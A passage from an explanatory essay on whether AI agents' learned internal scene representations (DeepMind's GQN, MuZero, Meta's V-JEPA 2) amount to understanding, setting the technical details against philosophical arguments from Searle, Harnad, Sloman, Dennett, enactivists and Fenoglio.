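# Whether an AI agent's internal scene representation counts as understanding

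## What an internal scene representation is and what is in dispute

An internal scene representation is the pattern of numbers in which an AI agent encodes its surroundings, including which objects are present, where they are, and how rooms connect. An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in a real or simulated environment, such as a robot arm with a camera or a program that plays a video game from the screen. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), an overview of Meta's research on agents with a physical or visual form, excludes robots and drones that a person controls remotely or that follow pre-programmed instructions, because they lack autonomy. It places a world model at the centre of an agent. This is an internal model that lets the system predict how its environment looks or changes.

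In most current agents, a neural network encodes the scene. A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. Training adjusts the multipliers, known as weights, until the outputs score well on a measure the engineers chose. The weights then stay fixed. For each image, the network computes a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. A scene representation consists of activations, usually a list of them (a vector) from one point in the network.

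The engineers choose the measure but not what any single activation stands for, and after training they generally cannot tell by looking. So an agent's encoding of a room can guide its actions well even if no person can read it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such an encoding means anything to the agent itself and, if it does, whether that amounts to understanding the room.

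### DeepMind's Generative Query Network

The Generative Query Network (GQN), built at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, is an unusually clean example. Eslami, Rezende and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *Neural scene representation and rendering*. Given views of a scene from a few positions, its two networks predict what the scene looks like from another position.

Suppose the system has M images of a room, x¹ to xᴹ, taken from viewpoints v¹ to vᴹ. Each viewpoint is five numbers: three for the camera's position, one for how far it turns sideways, one for how far it tilts. The representation network f converts each image, together with its viewpoint, into a vector, and the scene representation r is just the sum of these vectors:

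$$r = f(x^{1},\dots,x^{M}, v^{1},\dots,v^{M}) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} r_k$$

Because it is a sum, the order of the looks makes no difference, and every further look adds evidence to the same list of numbers. (The gain levels off beyond about 30 images.) The generation network g then receives r and a new viewpoint v, and yields a probability for every possible image x from there:

$$g(x \mid v, r) = \int g(x, z \mid v, r)\, dz$$

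The extra variable z is random and represents whatever the observations don't determine. If one object hides another, different draws of z give different complete and plausible rooms.

DeepMind trained both networks together to make the true image from the new viewpoint as probable as possible (strictly, to raise a lower bound on that probability, because calculating it exactly requires an integral that nobody can compute). The training set for the main experiment held two million simulated rooms, with five small images of each. Each room contained one to three objects, drawn from seven possible shapes, with random colours, sizes, positions and lighting. The data had no labels identifying the objects, such as which ones were spheres. The networks received the exact camera coordinates with every image. That is much more information than a person gets on walking into a room, but a robot could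 plausibly collect it for itself.

The argument depends mostly on the fact that the representation network does not receive the viewpoint from which the generator will have to draw, so r must already contain whatever the generator might need from any angle. Eslami and colleagues conclude that r must encode the number of objects, their positions and colours, the colours of the walls and even the position of a lamp that never appears in the picture, because the predictions could not be accurate otherwise. They are inferring content from performance, and the inference is fairly strong here because the predicted images were mostly indistinguishable from the true ones in rooms the system had never seen.

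The team built three versions of the representation network. Two of them represent a scene with 256 numbers, the figure people often repeat. The third, used for most of the experiments, keeps a 16-by-16 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. That makes 65,536 numbers, more than the 12,288 in a single input image. In one of the 256-number versions, changing an object's colour moved the vector in a similar direction whatever else was in the room. The same held for shape, size, the light and, less clearly, position. The analysis found no such pattern for any object property in the large version, although that version learned the prediction task fastest. Two networks trained on the same task and data can therefore both succeed while organising what they encode quite differently.

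With the tidier version, the team could do what they call scene algebra. If they take the vector for a room with a red sphere, subtract the vector for a blue sphere and add the vector for a blue cylinder, the generator draws a red cylinder. This works for several properties. It fails when the vectors come from different sets of viewpoints, and it cannot put the objects of two scenes into one room. A related test withheld red spheres from training, leaving only red things of other shapes and spheres of other colours. The system could still reconstruct a red sphere, but in roughly 30% to 50% of the samples it drew a red cylinder instead.

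In a further experiment the scenes were mazes, of which any one view shows very little. GQN combined several views and predicted others correctly. The team then trained a separate generator to draw the maze from above out of the same r. These top-down pictures never entered the representation network as observations, and no error signal from them ever reached its weights, so the layout of the maze was available in r without anyone having asked for a map. After about five observations the model's uncertainty had almost gone. (The separate generator resembles what researchers call a probe, a small model that they train to predict some human-chosen property from a network's activations, and some of the map-making may be its own work.)

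The last experiment comes closest to an agent in the full sense. The team trained a GQN on simulated scenes of a nine-joint robot arm and a coloured ball, froze the representation network, and let a controller learn by trial and error to reach the ball. The controller received a vector of 64 numbers instead of the image. It reached its final performance with about a quarter as many interactions as a standard method learning from raw pixels, and the advantage was greatest when the camera moved. This comparison excludes GQN's own training, which had already used four million scenes. In some settings the pixel learner ended up slightly better, which Eslami and colleagues attribute to task information lost in compression.

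GQN makes a good test case because of what its developers say about it. The abstract of *Neural scene representation and rendering* looks forward to machines that "autonomously learn to understand the world around them". In DeepMind's announcement of the paper, Eslami and Rezende (2018) go further, saying that the generator "imagines" unseen views, that the model has beliefs about a scene, and that it learns "much like infants and animals". Yet the paper admits towards the end that the resulting representations are "no longer directly interpretable by humans". A machine could understand a scene through representations that people can't interpret, so these statements are consistent, but they leave open what the vector is supposed to mean, and to whom.

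### How the training goal affects what people can read

Robots used maps long before they used learned vectors. A traditional map may be a point cloud, which is a list of positions where a sensor detected a surface, or a grid of voxels, which are small cubes that the program marks as full or empty. The engineer decides in advance what each number means, for example that the 4,017th is the state of a certain cube above a certain patch of floor, so anyone with the manual can read the map. Eslami and colleagues call such representations literal and see this as a weakness, because they grow quickly with the complexity of the scene and poorly represent things that bend, such as cloth or animals.

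There is no guide to what each of the 256 numbers in GQN's vector means, and one would be hard to write for a simple mathematical reason. If we rotate every vector r, which mixes its numbers with one another, and then undo the rotation in the weights with which the generator reads r, every predicted image stays exactly the same. The training goal scores only the images, so the score is the same whether one number stands for redness or redness is spread across all of them. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a theoretical study of a more recent kind of network, shows that even when training recovers the true variables of the world, it recovers them only up to a rotation.

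GQN's representation r can still be read, because the generator decodes it into pictures that people can interpret. A state may be legible by inspection, as a voxel map is, or with the help of a tool such as this decoder. GQN's training goal guarantees the decoder but does nothing to make r legible by inspection, and other training goals do not guarantee even a decoder.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the extreme case. It plays board games and Atari video games by planning ahead, without being given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe its three networks in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The first converts the observations so far into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and computes the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and computes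 a policy (which moves look promising) and a value (how well things will probably turn out). MuZero searches through imagined sequences of moves by applying these networks repeatedly, without ever converting a hidden state back into a picture of the board.

MuZero's training compares its predicted reward, value and policy with the results of actual play and search. The only other term in the loss is a penalty on large weights, so nothing compares the hidden state with the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues say explicitly that the hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, need not match the true state of the environment, and has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Trained this way, MuZero equalled the superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi of its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules. It also set a new record across 57 Atari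 games.

Evidence suggests that MuZero's hidden state is at least partly related to the environment, even though training puts so few constraints on it. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) studied a MuZero model with a hidden state of only four numbers on MountainCar, a toy problem in which a weak car has to get up a hill. Its plots indicate that the model learned essential parts of the car's dynamics, though its only training signal was a single number, the reward. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) added a decoder to MuZero and trained it to redraw the observation from the hidden state. The decoder redrew the stones in Go accurately. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, it got the outlines mostly right but left out the ball.

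The ball is missing from the decoded Breakout images, but the program's hidden state probably still holds what matters for the next move, in a form that this decoder could not turn into pixels. The program with the decoder played at nearly the usual level (an average score of about 359, against 383 without the decoder), which is hard to explain if its hidden state held nothing about the ball. A ball covers very little of the screen, so its absence barely affects an error measure taken over the whole picture. Guei and colleagues also point to the difficulty of learning complex Atari images. Another concern is that training a decoder along with the rest of the system may change the states it is meant to reveal. If so, the change did not matter much for play. Strength rose a little in some games and fell a little in others, and *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*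 (2020) had already reported that a similar addition left MuZero's behaviour qualitatively the same.

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, stands between GQN and MuZero. It predicts the world, as GQN does, but it does not predict pictures. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. They blank out parts of a clip, and the system has to predict the embedding of what is missing, an embedding being the vector that a network assigns to a piece of input. With E for the encoder, P for the predictor, x for the clip with gaps, y for the full clip and Δ for a marker of where the gaps are, training minimises

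$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

where Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder itself. The target of the prediction is therefore one of the system's own internal states. The arrangement has an obvious way of going wrong, because an encoder that gave every video the same vector would make prediction trivial, and the slow copy is there, along with a rule that no training signal passes through the target, to prevent this. It also has an obvious attraction. A system that must predict pixels has to spend effort on the position of every blade of grass in a field. Predicting embeddings lets the encoder drop what is unpredictable and keep, say, the path of a moving object.

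The resulting states can be used to control a robot. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, the system controlled arms in two laboratories that were absent from its data. It encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible actions in embedding space, and executes the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal's embedding. Over ten trials per task in each laboratory, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and did the same with a box 65% of the time. It succeeded 25% of the time on a separate task that required only grasping the box. Someone also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, because the system's estimate of direction changed with the camera's position.

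Nothing in this process produces an image for a person to look at. *Probing the Latent World* (2026), a study that searches for readable structure in such models, observes that they deliberately lack a pixel decoder and that this design makes their states hard to interpret. Assran and colleagues later trained a separate decoder to turn the embeddings into "human-interpretable pixels". It shows a blurred but recognisable scene in which a cup moves with the simulated gripper if the gripper has closed on it, and stays where it is if the gripper is open.

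Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, places systems like these on a spectrum, from models that must reconstruct what they see, to those that predict embeddings, and then to those that, like MuZero, keep only what bears on reward. Kim's main claim is that a state is better when it keeps what its task requires and discards what interferes, not when it simply preserves more. If Kim is right, better engineering won't by itself make these states legible to people, because the details that let a person recognise a scene are often ones a controller doesn't need.

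### What agents use in 2026

These experiments tested GQN only in synthetic rooms, and the field has since moved to larger systems. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the systems that now control robots, vehicles and other embodied agents. Many are vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a verbal instruction more or less directly to movements. Others contain a world model that predicts either future video or future internal states, and a newer group generates the predicted future and the action together. The survey's definition of a world model makes decoding the state back into observations optional.

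*Do-JEPA* (2026) notes that models that predict embeddings now drive planners as well as video models that respond to actions. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) raises a concern about this trend. Passing a compact internal state straight to a planner is efficient for the machine, but the state is "not directly auditable by humans", and operators of safety-critical systems must be able to check what the system takes its situation to be. The survey suggests translating internal states into structured, readable information, but found no work that had explored this systematically. Such a translator would address what the states mean to humans, but even a perfect one would not by itself settle whether they meant anything before translation.

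### Three questions

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together three questions about a state such as r.

A state carries information about the scene if one could predict facts about the room from its numbers. GQN's state, r, clearly does, as the top-down maps show. But this standard is low, because the camera images carry the same information. GQN computes r from the images and viewpoints alone, so r cannot contain anything about a particular room that they lack. It does make some facts easier to extract. Representations vary in how accessible they make such facts, and success at a task is an uncertain guide to that accessibility. According to *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, a representation that scrambles an object's position with its colour may do well on narrow tasks and then fail when the world changes. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) makes the broader point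 that accurate prediction does not in general imply that a model has recovered the hidden causes behind what it predicts.

One dispute is whether an internal state is about the scene for the system itself or only for the people who interpret it. A photograph carries information about a room, but that does not make it meaningful to the drawer that holds it. A voxel map is about the room, and people can read it, but arguably it is about the room only because engineers decided what its cells would stand for. Philosophers call this derived meaning, in contrast to original meaning, which a state has in its own right. No engineer assigned content to the numbers in GQN's vector, and people cannot read them, yet the generator uses them to draw and the controller uses them to reach. It is disputed whether such use is enough to make the vector about the scene for the system. The same question arises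 with errors. When the scene held a red sphere and the generator drew a red cylinder, the system may have been wrong about the scene, or it may only have produced an output that people who knew what was in the room call wrong. After training, the mismatch has no consequences for the generator on its own. For the arm, a state that puts the ball in the wrong place leads to a miss and a lower reward. Some theories of representation hold that consequences of this kind are what make misrepresentation possible, while others regard them as irrelevant.

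The engineering papers use the word "understanding" in several senses. In Assran and colleagues' paper it heads the sections on classifying video clips and answering questions about them, so "understanding" there is in effect a score, such as 77.3% accuracy on a benchmark of hand motions. Eslami and Rezende want more than this. Their goal is machines that "fully understand their surroundings", and their examples are where the nearest surface to sit on is, what the sofa is made of and where the light switch is likely to be. GQN was never tested on any of these. Knowing that a surface is for sitting on seems to involve knowing about bodies, purposes and other rooms, and a vector that can be used to generate flawless pictures of a chair from every side might contribute nothing to that knowledge. The journal article also says that total scene understanding involves more than representing three-dimensional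 structure.

A person can consistently hold that r carries information about the room but has no meaning for the system, as with the photograph. A person can also accept that r is about the room for the system and still deny that anything in the system understands the room. How easily people can read a state doesn't settle any of these three questions, since the voxel map is the most readable state considered here and also the one whose meaning most clearly comes from people.

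## Philosophical arguments on whether meaning comes from the system or its interpreters

Long before DeepMind built GQN, philosophers argued about whether a machine's internal states could mean something to the machine or only to the people who build, read and use it. Much of the argument goes back to a 1980 article.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them too. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it say no, even though the story doesn't include the answer. Schank's program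 could do the same because it held general information about restaurants.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing. Rules in English tell him how to match the symbols in the second batch to those in the first, and more rules, which come with the third, tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes, which is all he means by "formal". He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script (the information about restaurants), the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the rules a program and his replies answers. In time the rules and his skill become so good that his answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to the people outside, both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands only the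 English.

Searle concludes that running the program can't be what would make a computer understand Chinese, because the man has everything the program could give a computer and running it did not make him understand Chinese. The rules deal only with the shapes of symbols (syntax), not with what the symbols stand for (semantics). Any meaning the computer's symbols appear to have is, Searle writes, "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He attributes thinking to the brain's causal powers, and considers it an empirical question whether some other chemistry could have the same powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he restated the conclusion in 2010 to cover both consciousness and intentionality, the property of being about something.

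Critics at Berkeley answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, scratch paper and stacks of symbols, understands Chinese even if he doesn't. In response to this systems reply, Searle has the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. If the critics insist that he now contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle answers that the English one knows the stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only the information that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if the right input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since at some level of description it also processes information.

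This answer is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person can have properties that the person lacks. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't prove that nothing inside him understands. Searle complains that defenders of the systems reply insist without argument that the system must understand, but they can make much the same complaint about his insistence that it doesn't.

The reply that bears most directly on scene representations came from Yale. This "robot reply" holds that a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs would have genuine understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the idea is that symbols get their meaning through the agent's causal relations to the things they apply to. Searle first responds that if the camera and limbs are necessary, the reply concedes that understanding isn't purely a matter of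 manipulating symbols. He then imagines his room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before. He argues that the robot moves about because of its wiring and program, and has no states that are about anything.

### What a camera and a learned code add

We can repeat the test with GQN's robot arm. The man in the room receives pages of pixel values, multiplies them by the network's weights, and adds up the results to get 64 numbers. He does more multiplication to get the numbers that move the joints, but he never learns that there is a ball. Having the system learn its own code doesn't change this, because he could also carry out the training by hand. If his ignorance shows that following a rulebook isn't understanding, it shows the same about using a learned code.

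Chang-Eop Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the Chinese room is persuasive largely because of how AI worked in 1980. A designer wrote the rules in advance, and the symbols were unconnected tokens, so "mountain" was no closer to "river" than to anything else. Nobody writes the rules of a trained network, and its internal states form a geometry in which related things have related positions. In one of Kim's examples, a small network trained on clock arithmetic (addition that starts again from zero past a certain number) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which decompose a signal into waves, although neither the data nor the design contained that method. GQN's scene algebra depends on the same kind of geometry.

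Kim does not claim to refute Searle's argument, and these facts couldn't refute it, because Searle's conclusion covers any formal program and he had already considered something like a neural network. Some of his critics imagined a program that simulates, in parallel, the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the rulebook with a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse, and had the man open and close valves until the right answers came out. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. Kim's point leaves Searle's reasoning intact but weakens the intuition behind it. That still damages the argument, because its main premise rests on what seems obvious when we imagine the room.

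The robot's camera is a bigger problem for Searle's argument than its learning is. Searle answered the systems reply by having the man in the Chinese room internalise the whole system, but a robot has physical parts that he can't internalise. Even if he memorises every weight, he still needs the camera to send him numbers. If he uses his own eyes instead, he will see the ball. Searle's answer therefore doesn't refute the view that the whole robot has states about the ball, and he needs a different argument against it.

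Searle also argues that if we met a robot that behaved just like a person, we would rightly credit it with a mind, but only until we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. The mind would then be an unnecessary hypothesis. He says we keep the hypothesis for dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour without it and because they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are. This argument is weaker, because a complete account of a dog's neurons would presumably also explain its behaviour without mentioning beliefs, and nobody would conclude that the dog had none. Searle's case then rests entirely on what the dog is made of, and he doesn't say which causal powers of that material produce meaning.

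The standard for a scene vector to have meaning is also lower than the standard for a person to understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that a robot could have the desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any human language. The Chinese room argument is persuasive mostly because the man so obviously doesn't follow the stories, but following a story is much harder than having a state that is about a ball.

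If Searle is right, the symbols in his Chinese room get their meaning from Chinese readers outside it. Nobody can read the individual numbers in GQN's vector, so they would lack even this derived meaning. The engineers call the whole vector a scene representation, which perhaps gives it a little meaning as a whole, but not number by number. The arm's success would then be a matter of cause and effect, with no meaning involved.

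### Original meaning and the grounding problem

The usual description of this borrowing comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who distinguished original from derived meaning. An encyclopedia is about things only because people wrote it and use it to learn about them, so its meaning is derived. Its meaning is still derived if someone puts it into a computer that answers typed questions. A chess program seems more independent, since its states track the position on the board and it even has a goal of sorts, but people gave it that goal. If every meaningful thing got its meaning from a further interpreter, the chain would never end, so it seems that something must have original meaning, and human thought is the obvious candidate.

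In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the symbol grounding problem for AI, which is how the meanings of symbols that a program handles only by their shapes could be grounded "in anything but other meaningless symbols" (quoted in Müller, 2007, *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*). If a program defines "chair" using "seat" and "leg", it has only produced more symbols. For the meaning to belong to the system, something has to connect the symbol to chairs without relying on a person to interpret it.

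Harnad's question does not apply neatly to GQN. In an older program, engineers picked a token for "chair" and could have picked any other. GQN computes its vector from images of the scene, so the vector is connected to the scene from the start. The numbers are still arbitrary up to a rotation, but rotating the vectors wouldn't change how they relate to one another or to the images. However, we still lack a reason to think that this kind of connection is enough for meaning.

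Müller gives an example in which a reliable causal connection isn't enough for meaning. A stone called the Weather Rock hangs from a tree in the garden of a club in St Kilda, Australia. A sign next to it explains that it is raining when the rock is wet and windy when the rock swings. The weather causes these changes very reliably, yet nobody supposes that being wet means anything to the rock.

Müller concludes that we need to distinguish three cases. Smoke carries information about fire, in that someone could infer fire from smoke. An F on an exam represents failure for a person. And a pattern of nerve activity might represent heat at a fingertip because that is its function in the body, whatever anyone thinks about it. Müller leaves open whether there are any functions of this last kind. The strip of two metals in a simple thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes, represents temperature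 for us. It has the function of measuring temperature because someone put it there to do so, and it would seem to lose that function if we used the thermostat for another purpose.

Müller discusses Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who claimed to build robots without representations, and argues that the older robots had none either. Their designers had labelled certain states as maps and plans, but these "mean nothing to the system itself". People can read the number 20 in a computer's register but not the weights of a neural network, so only the number looks like a representation. Müller thinks this readability has no bearing on whether anything is being represented.

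On this account, neither a readable voxel map nor GQN's vector represents the room for the robot, although the map represents it for us and the vector mostly doesn't. But Müller's argument works better for the map. He reasons that a programmer's decision to treat a string of digits as a location is irrelevant to how the machine runs, and nobody made such a decision about GQN's numbers, whose effects result from training. If a function can come from natural selection or learning, as function-based theories of content hold, the numbers may have a function that doesn't depend on us. Müller's claim that a machine's states mean nothing to the machine therefore assumes an answer to the question he leaves open.

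### What it takes for the machine itself to understand

In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Aaron Sloman, then at the University of Sussex, argued that the machine itself must understand its internal representations. AI researchers were writing programs that translated sentences or pictures into an internal representation, and they described the result as understanding. Sloman objected that if the machine does not understand that representation, the translation is hardly an improvement on a filing cabinet. Moreover, if all understanding consisted of translating, it could never start, so at some point a state must have meaning for the machine without further translation.

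Sloman starts from what a symbol does inside the machine that uses it. For a simple computer, a symbol refers to an object if it makes the computer's activities relate to or involve that object. A symbol means that something is the case if, in certain contexts, it causes the computer to do certain things only when that is the case. A memory address refers in this sense because it directs the machine's operations to one location, whether or not anyone interprets it. Sloman calls this a primitive sort of meaning, and it is very limited.

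Reference to objects outside the machine is harder to explain, and Sloman's proposal for it suits learned scene codes well. If a system uses an internal structure to guide its actions and predict their consequences, the structure is about the kinds of environment in which those actions and predictions would fit what actually happens. Several different environments may qualify, so the meaning stays partly open. A causal link to the world, through a camera or through messages from another agent, narrows it down. Without such a link, Sloman says, a thinker could think only about some possible world and never about this one. By that standard, the vectors that GQN computed for its robot arm refer at most to simulated balls, because GQN was only ever connected to simulated balls.

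The arm's vector seems to satisfy Sloman's basic conditions. It makes the arm go left mostly when the ball is on the left, so it has some meaning to the system, whether or not people can read it. But Sloman adds that a system that understands in a fuller sense can find and correct mistakes in its own stored symbols, and can use the same symbol to ask a question, record a fact or set a goal.

Nothing in a logic circuit's formal operations makes 1 mean true, because the circuit runs exactly as before if we swap 1 with 0 and "and" with "or". Sloman finds the difference between true and false partly in checking, which true statements survive, and more deeply in desires, since true beliefs generally allow a creature to get what it wants by planning. For this to apply to a machine, information has to matter to it, and it must be able to form and revise its own desires. GQN's arm has nothing like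 this beyond a reward signal during training.

Sloman thinks the ordinary word "understand" covers a cluster of abilities with no sharp boundary, and that different animals and machines have different parts of the cluster. He would therefore not ask whether the arm really understands. This will frustrate anyone who wants a yes or a no, but unlike Searle's appeal to unspecified causal powers, we can at least use it to work out what to look for in an actual machine.

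### Dennett's coin detector

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the assumption, common to most of this debate, that human thoughts have a kind of meaning that artefacts lack. His example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters, which he calls a two-bitser because "two bits" is slang for 25 cents. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into state Q and accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless metal disc also puts it into Q, and we say that the machine has made a mistake.

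Now suppose the machine goes to Panama. Standard American vending machines could not distinguish the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from quarters, because American mints struck them from the same metal stock. In Panama, Q counts as detecting a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter is now the worthless disc. People want the machine for a different purpose, though its insides are the same. If the local drinks company picked the machine because it could detect balboas, then the first balboa it accepts is a correct detection. Dennett says that if the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing.

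Most philosophers are happy to accept this about vending machines. Dennett thinks the same holds for people. Suppose Jones is moved, without knowing it, to a planet that has no horses but has "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. He looks out of the window at one. Dennett's opponents believe there must be a fact about whether he wrongly takes it for a horse or rightly takes it for a schmorse. Dennett denies this.

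He motivates this with a story about a robot. You want to see the 25th century, so you build a robot to carry the capsule in which you will hibernate until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. If no artefact can have original meaning, the robot's states have only the meaning they derive from your purposes, however sophisticated it becomes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people as survival machines for their genes, and the robot is a survival machine for you. If the robot's meaning is derived, then by the same reasoning so is ours.

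*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) denies that Dennett's discussion shows that the contents of thoughts are derived. One difficulty for this view is that derived meaning needs someone to derive it from. The robot can inherit your purposes, but genes have no purposes to pass on, and natural selection has no foresight. Dennett admits that it is awkward to make our literal meaning depend on the metaphorical purposes of genes. If human meaning arose from a process that contained no meaning, we might as well call it original, even though it has a history.

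But that answer could also support the case for meaning in machines. If natural selection can produce meaning where there was none, we need a reason why training couldn't. The most likely reason is that engineers choose what a network is trained for, whereas nobody directed evolution. It is unclear how much this difference matters for GQN, because DeepMind's engineers chose the prediction task but not what the vector would encode. Dennett's argument is therefore a better reason to judge people and machines by the same standard than to conclude that human meaning is derived.

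We can also retell the Panama story with a scene vector. Suppose engineers train an arm to reach for an orange ball, and a fruit packer then buys it to pick oranges. An orange produces the same vector as the ball did, and the arm makes the same movement. On Dennett's view, the arm's role determines whether the vector now correctly represents an orange or misrepresents it as a ball. Decoding every number in the vector wouldn't settle the question, so an unreadable vector is no worse a candidate for having meaning than a readable one. If both interpretations fit the arm's role equally well, then on this view no further fact makes one of them correct.

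### Whether anything is at stake for the system

Enactivists, who work in cognitive science and philosophy, understand the mind as part of the activity by which a living thing keeps itself going. They argue that a robot arm's scene vector, however accurate it is, can mean nothing to the arm, because nothing can go well or badly for the arm. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium dies without it, whereas the arm will be in the same condition whether or not it reaches the ball. A miss during training lowers the arm's reward, but the reward is only a number used to adjust its weights. Adding a camera would not answer this objection, and neither would making the vector readable to people.

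Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, reply that simple organisms, like programs, only follow rules, since a bacterium does whatever its state and the forces acting on it determine. If meaning could develop from such beginnings, there is no reason in principle why it couldn't develop in software. They argue that this requires a system to see itself as having goals. They define a thing's first-person meaning as the relation the system recognises between that thing and its own goals and abilities, given the environment. They claim only that software could have what they call cold meaning, which is the information without any feeling.

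Their program starts with no information about its goals or abilities and works them out by observing its own behaviour. It records what was true before and after each action, and uses these records to learn what each action requires and brings about. It also learns which conditions its behaviour could be interpreted as aiming at, and stores these as its goals. It can then explain an earlier action by what the action achieved, either a goal or something a later action needed.

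The comparison with bacteria does not address the objection, because enactivists can agree that a bacterium obeys physical law and still point out that, unlike the program, it ceases to exist when things go badly. Botelho and colleagues also allow a system to regard itself as having goals that it does not really have, and it is hard to see how a mistaken self-description could make anything matter to the system. The program stores its goals under a label, "Goal", that its programmers chose. Müller had criticized this kind of labelling, in which people call a data structure a plan and then say that the system intends something.

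Botelho and colleagues may also be asking for too much. Dennett mentions the cuckoo chick, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest as soon as it hatches. The chick surely has no idea what this is for, but Dennett maintains that the activity still has a meaning for it. If he is right, a system can have states that mean something to it without recognising that they do. GQN's controller doesn't represent itself as pursuing anything, so it fails Botelho and colleagues' test, but on Dennett's view that alone wouldn't count against it.

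The enactivist objection is strong against the claim that anything matters to today's robots, but it is less clear that it settles what their states are about. Botelho and colleagues separate these two questions and say that their work deals only with the first. An enactivist who infers "the vector isn't about the ball for the arm" from "the ball doesn't matter to the arm" needs the further premise that a state can be about something for a system only if something matters to that system. Sloman thinks that full human understanding requires information to matter, but he credits ordinary computers with primitive meaning that does not require this.

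### Meaning as a public practice

Another objection is that meaning lies outside any individual, living or not. Enzo Fenoglio makes this argument in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), mainly about language models but also about world models. He takes it from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, which he called language games. Wittgenstein imagined someone who writes S in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns. He argued that because nobody else can check the entries, there is no difference between using S correctly and only seeming to, so S has no meaning. Fenoglio adds the American philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to take on a commitment that other people can challenge and hold you responsible for.

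Fenoglio argues that machines take on no commitments. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for its consequences, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. In his view, greater capability would not change this. A richer internal model of the world only gives people a more elaborate artefact to interpret, because "a world model is a representation without a practice".

Fenoglio anticipates a defence of Yann LeCun's JEPA design, the family that includes Meta's V-JEPA 2. These systems keep only what is relevant to the task, which sounds like the selective, situated kind of meaning that Wittgenstein described. He replies that the designers decide what is relevant when they write the objective. The system drops some details and keeps others, but nothing in it determines which omissions are correct. People in a shared practice, by contrast, can dispute what matters and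 change their minds about it, and they are accountable for the result.

If this is right, an unreadable vector has no content until people interpret it. Researchers who train a tool to decode the vector, supposing that they are finding its meaning, would be giving it one. A machine concept that no person could ever learn would not count as a concept. Whether people can read the state matters more on this view and Searle's than on the other positions considered here.

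Sloman directly challenges this view with the slogan "Representation is prior to communication". He argues that creatures stored information, formed percepts and made plans before any of them could talk, and that each child does the same. Using a public language also requires a lot of internal processing, which must already work with representations of some kind. A dog that remembers where its food is has undertaken no commitments, but it would be strange to conclude that its memory isn't about the food.

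Fenoglio could accept this, because he doesn't deny that representation occurs, only that it is the source of meaning in the sense that involves reasons and responsibility. His argument is therefore good evidence that a scene vector is not an assertion and that the arm is not answerable for it, but much weaker evidence that the vector isn't about the ball.

The two sides disagree most sharply about mistakes. When a robot arm reaches for a ball and closes on empty air, the physical result seems to correct it without any community being involved. The diarist's S never had such a check. Fenoglio would presumably answer that closing on empty air is a failure only because engineers wanted the arm to reach the ball. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in human practices, with others able to challenge and sanction them. But he says no test of behaviour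 could show that a system had such a place, because that depends on its position among others and not on what it can do.

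## Theories of representation applied to a learned scene vector

If a robot arm that closes on empty air has failed only because engineers wanted it to reach the ball, then a machine's mistakes exist only from some person's point of view. Since the 1980s, several philosophers have tried to explain content without relying on any such person. They try to explain what makes a physical state about one thing rather than another, and what makes it wrong, using only things that have no meaning of their own, such as causes, correlations and histories. An explanation that relied on a reader or an intention would be circular, because reading and intending already involve content.

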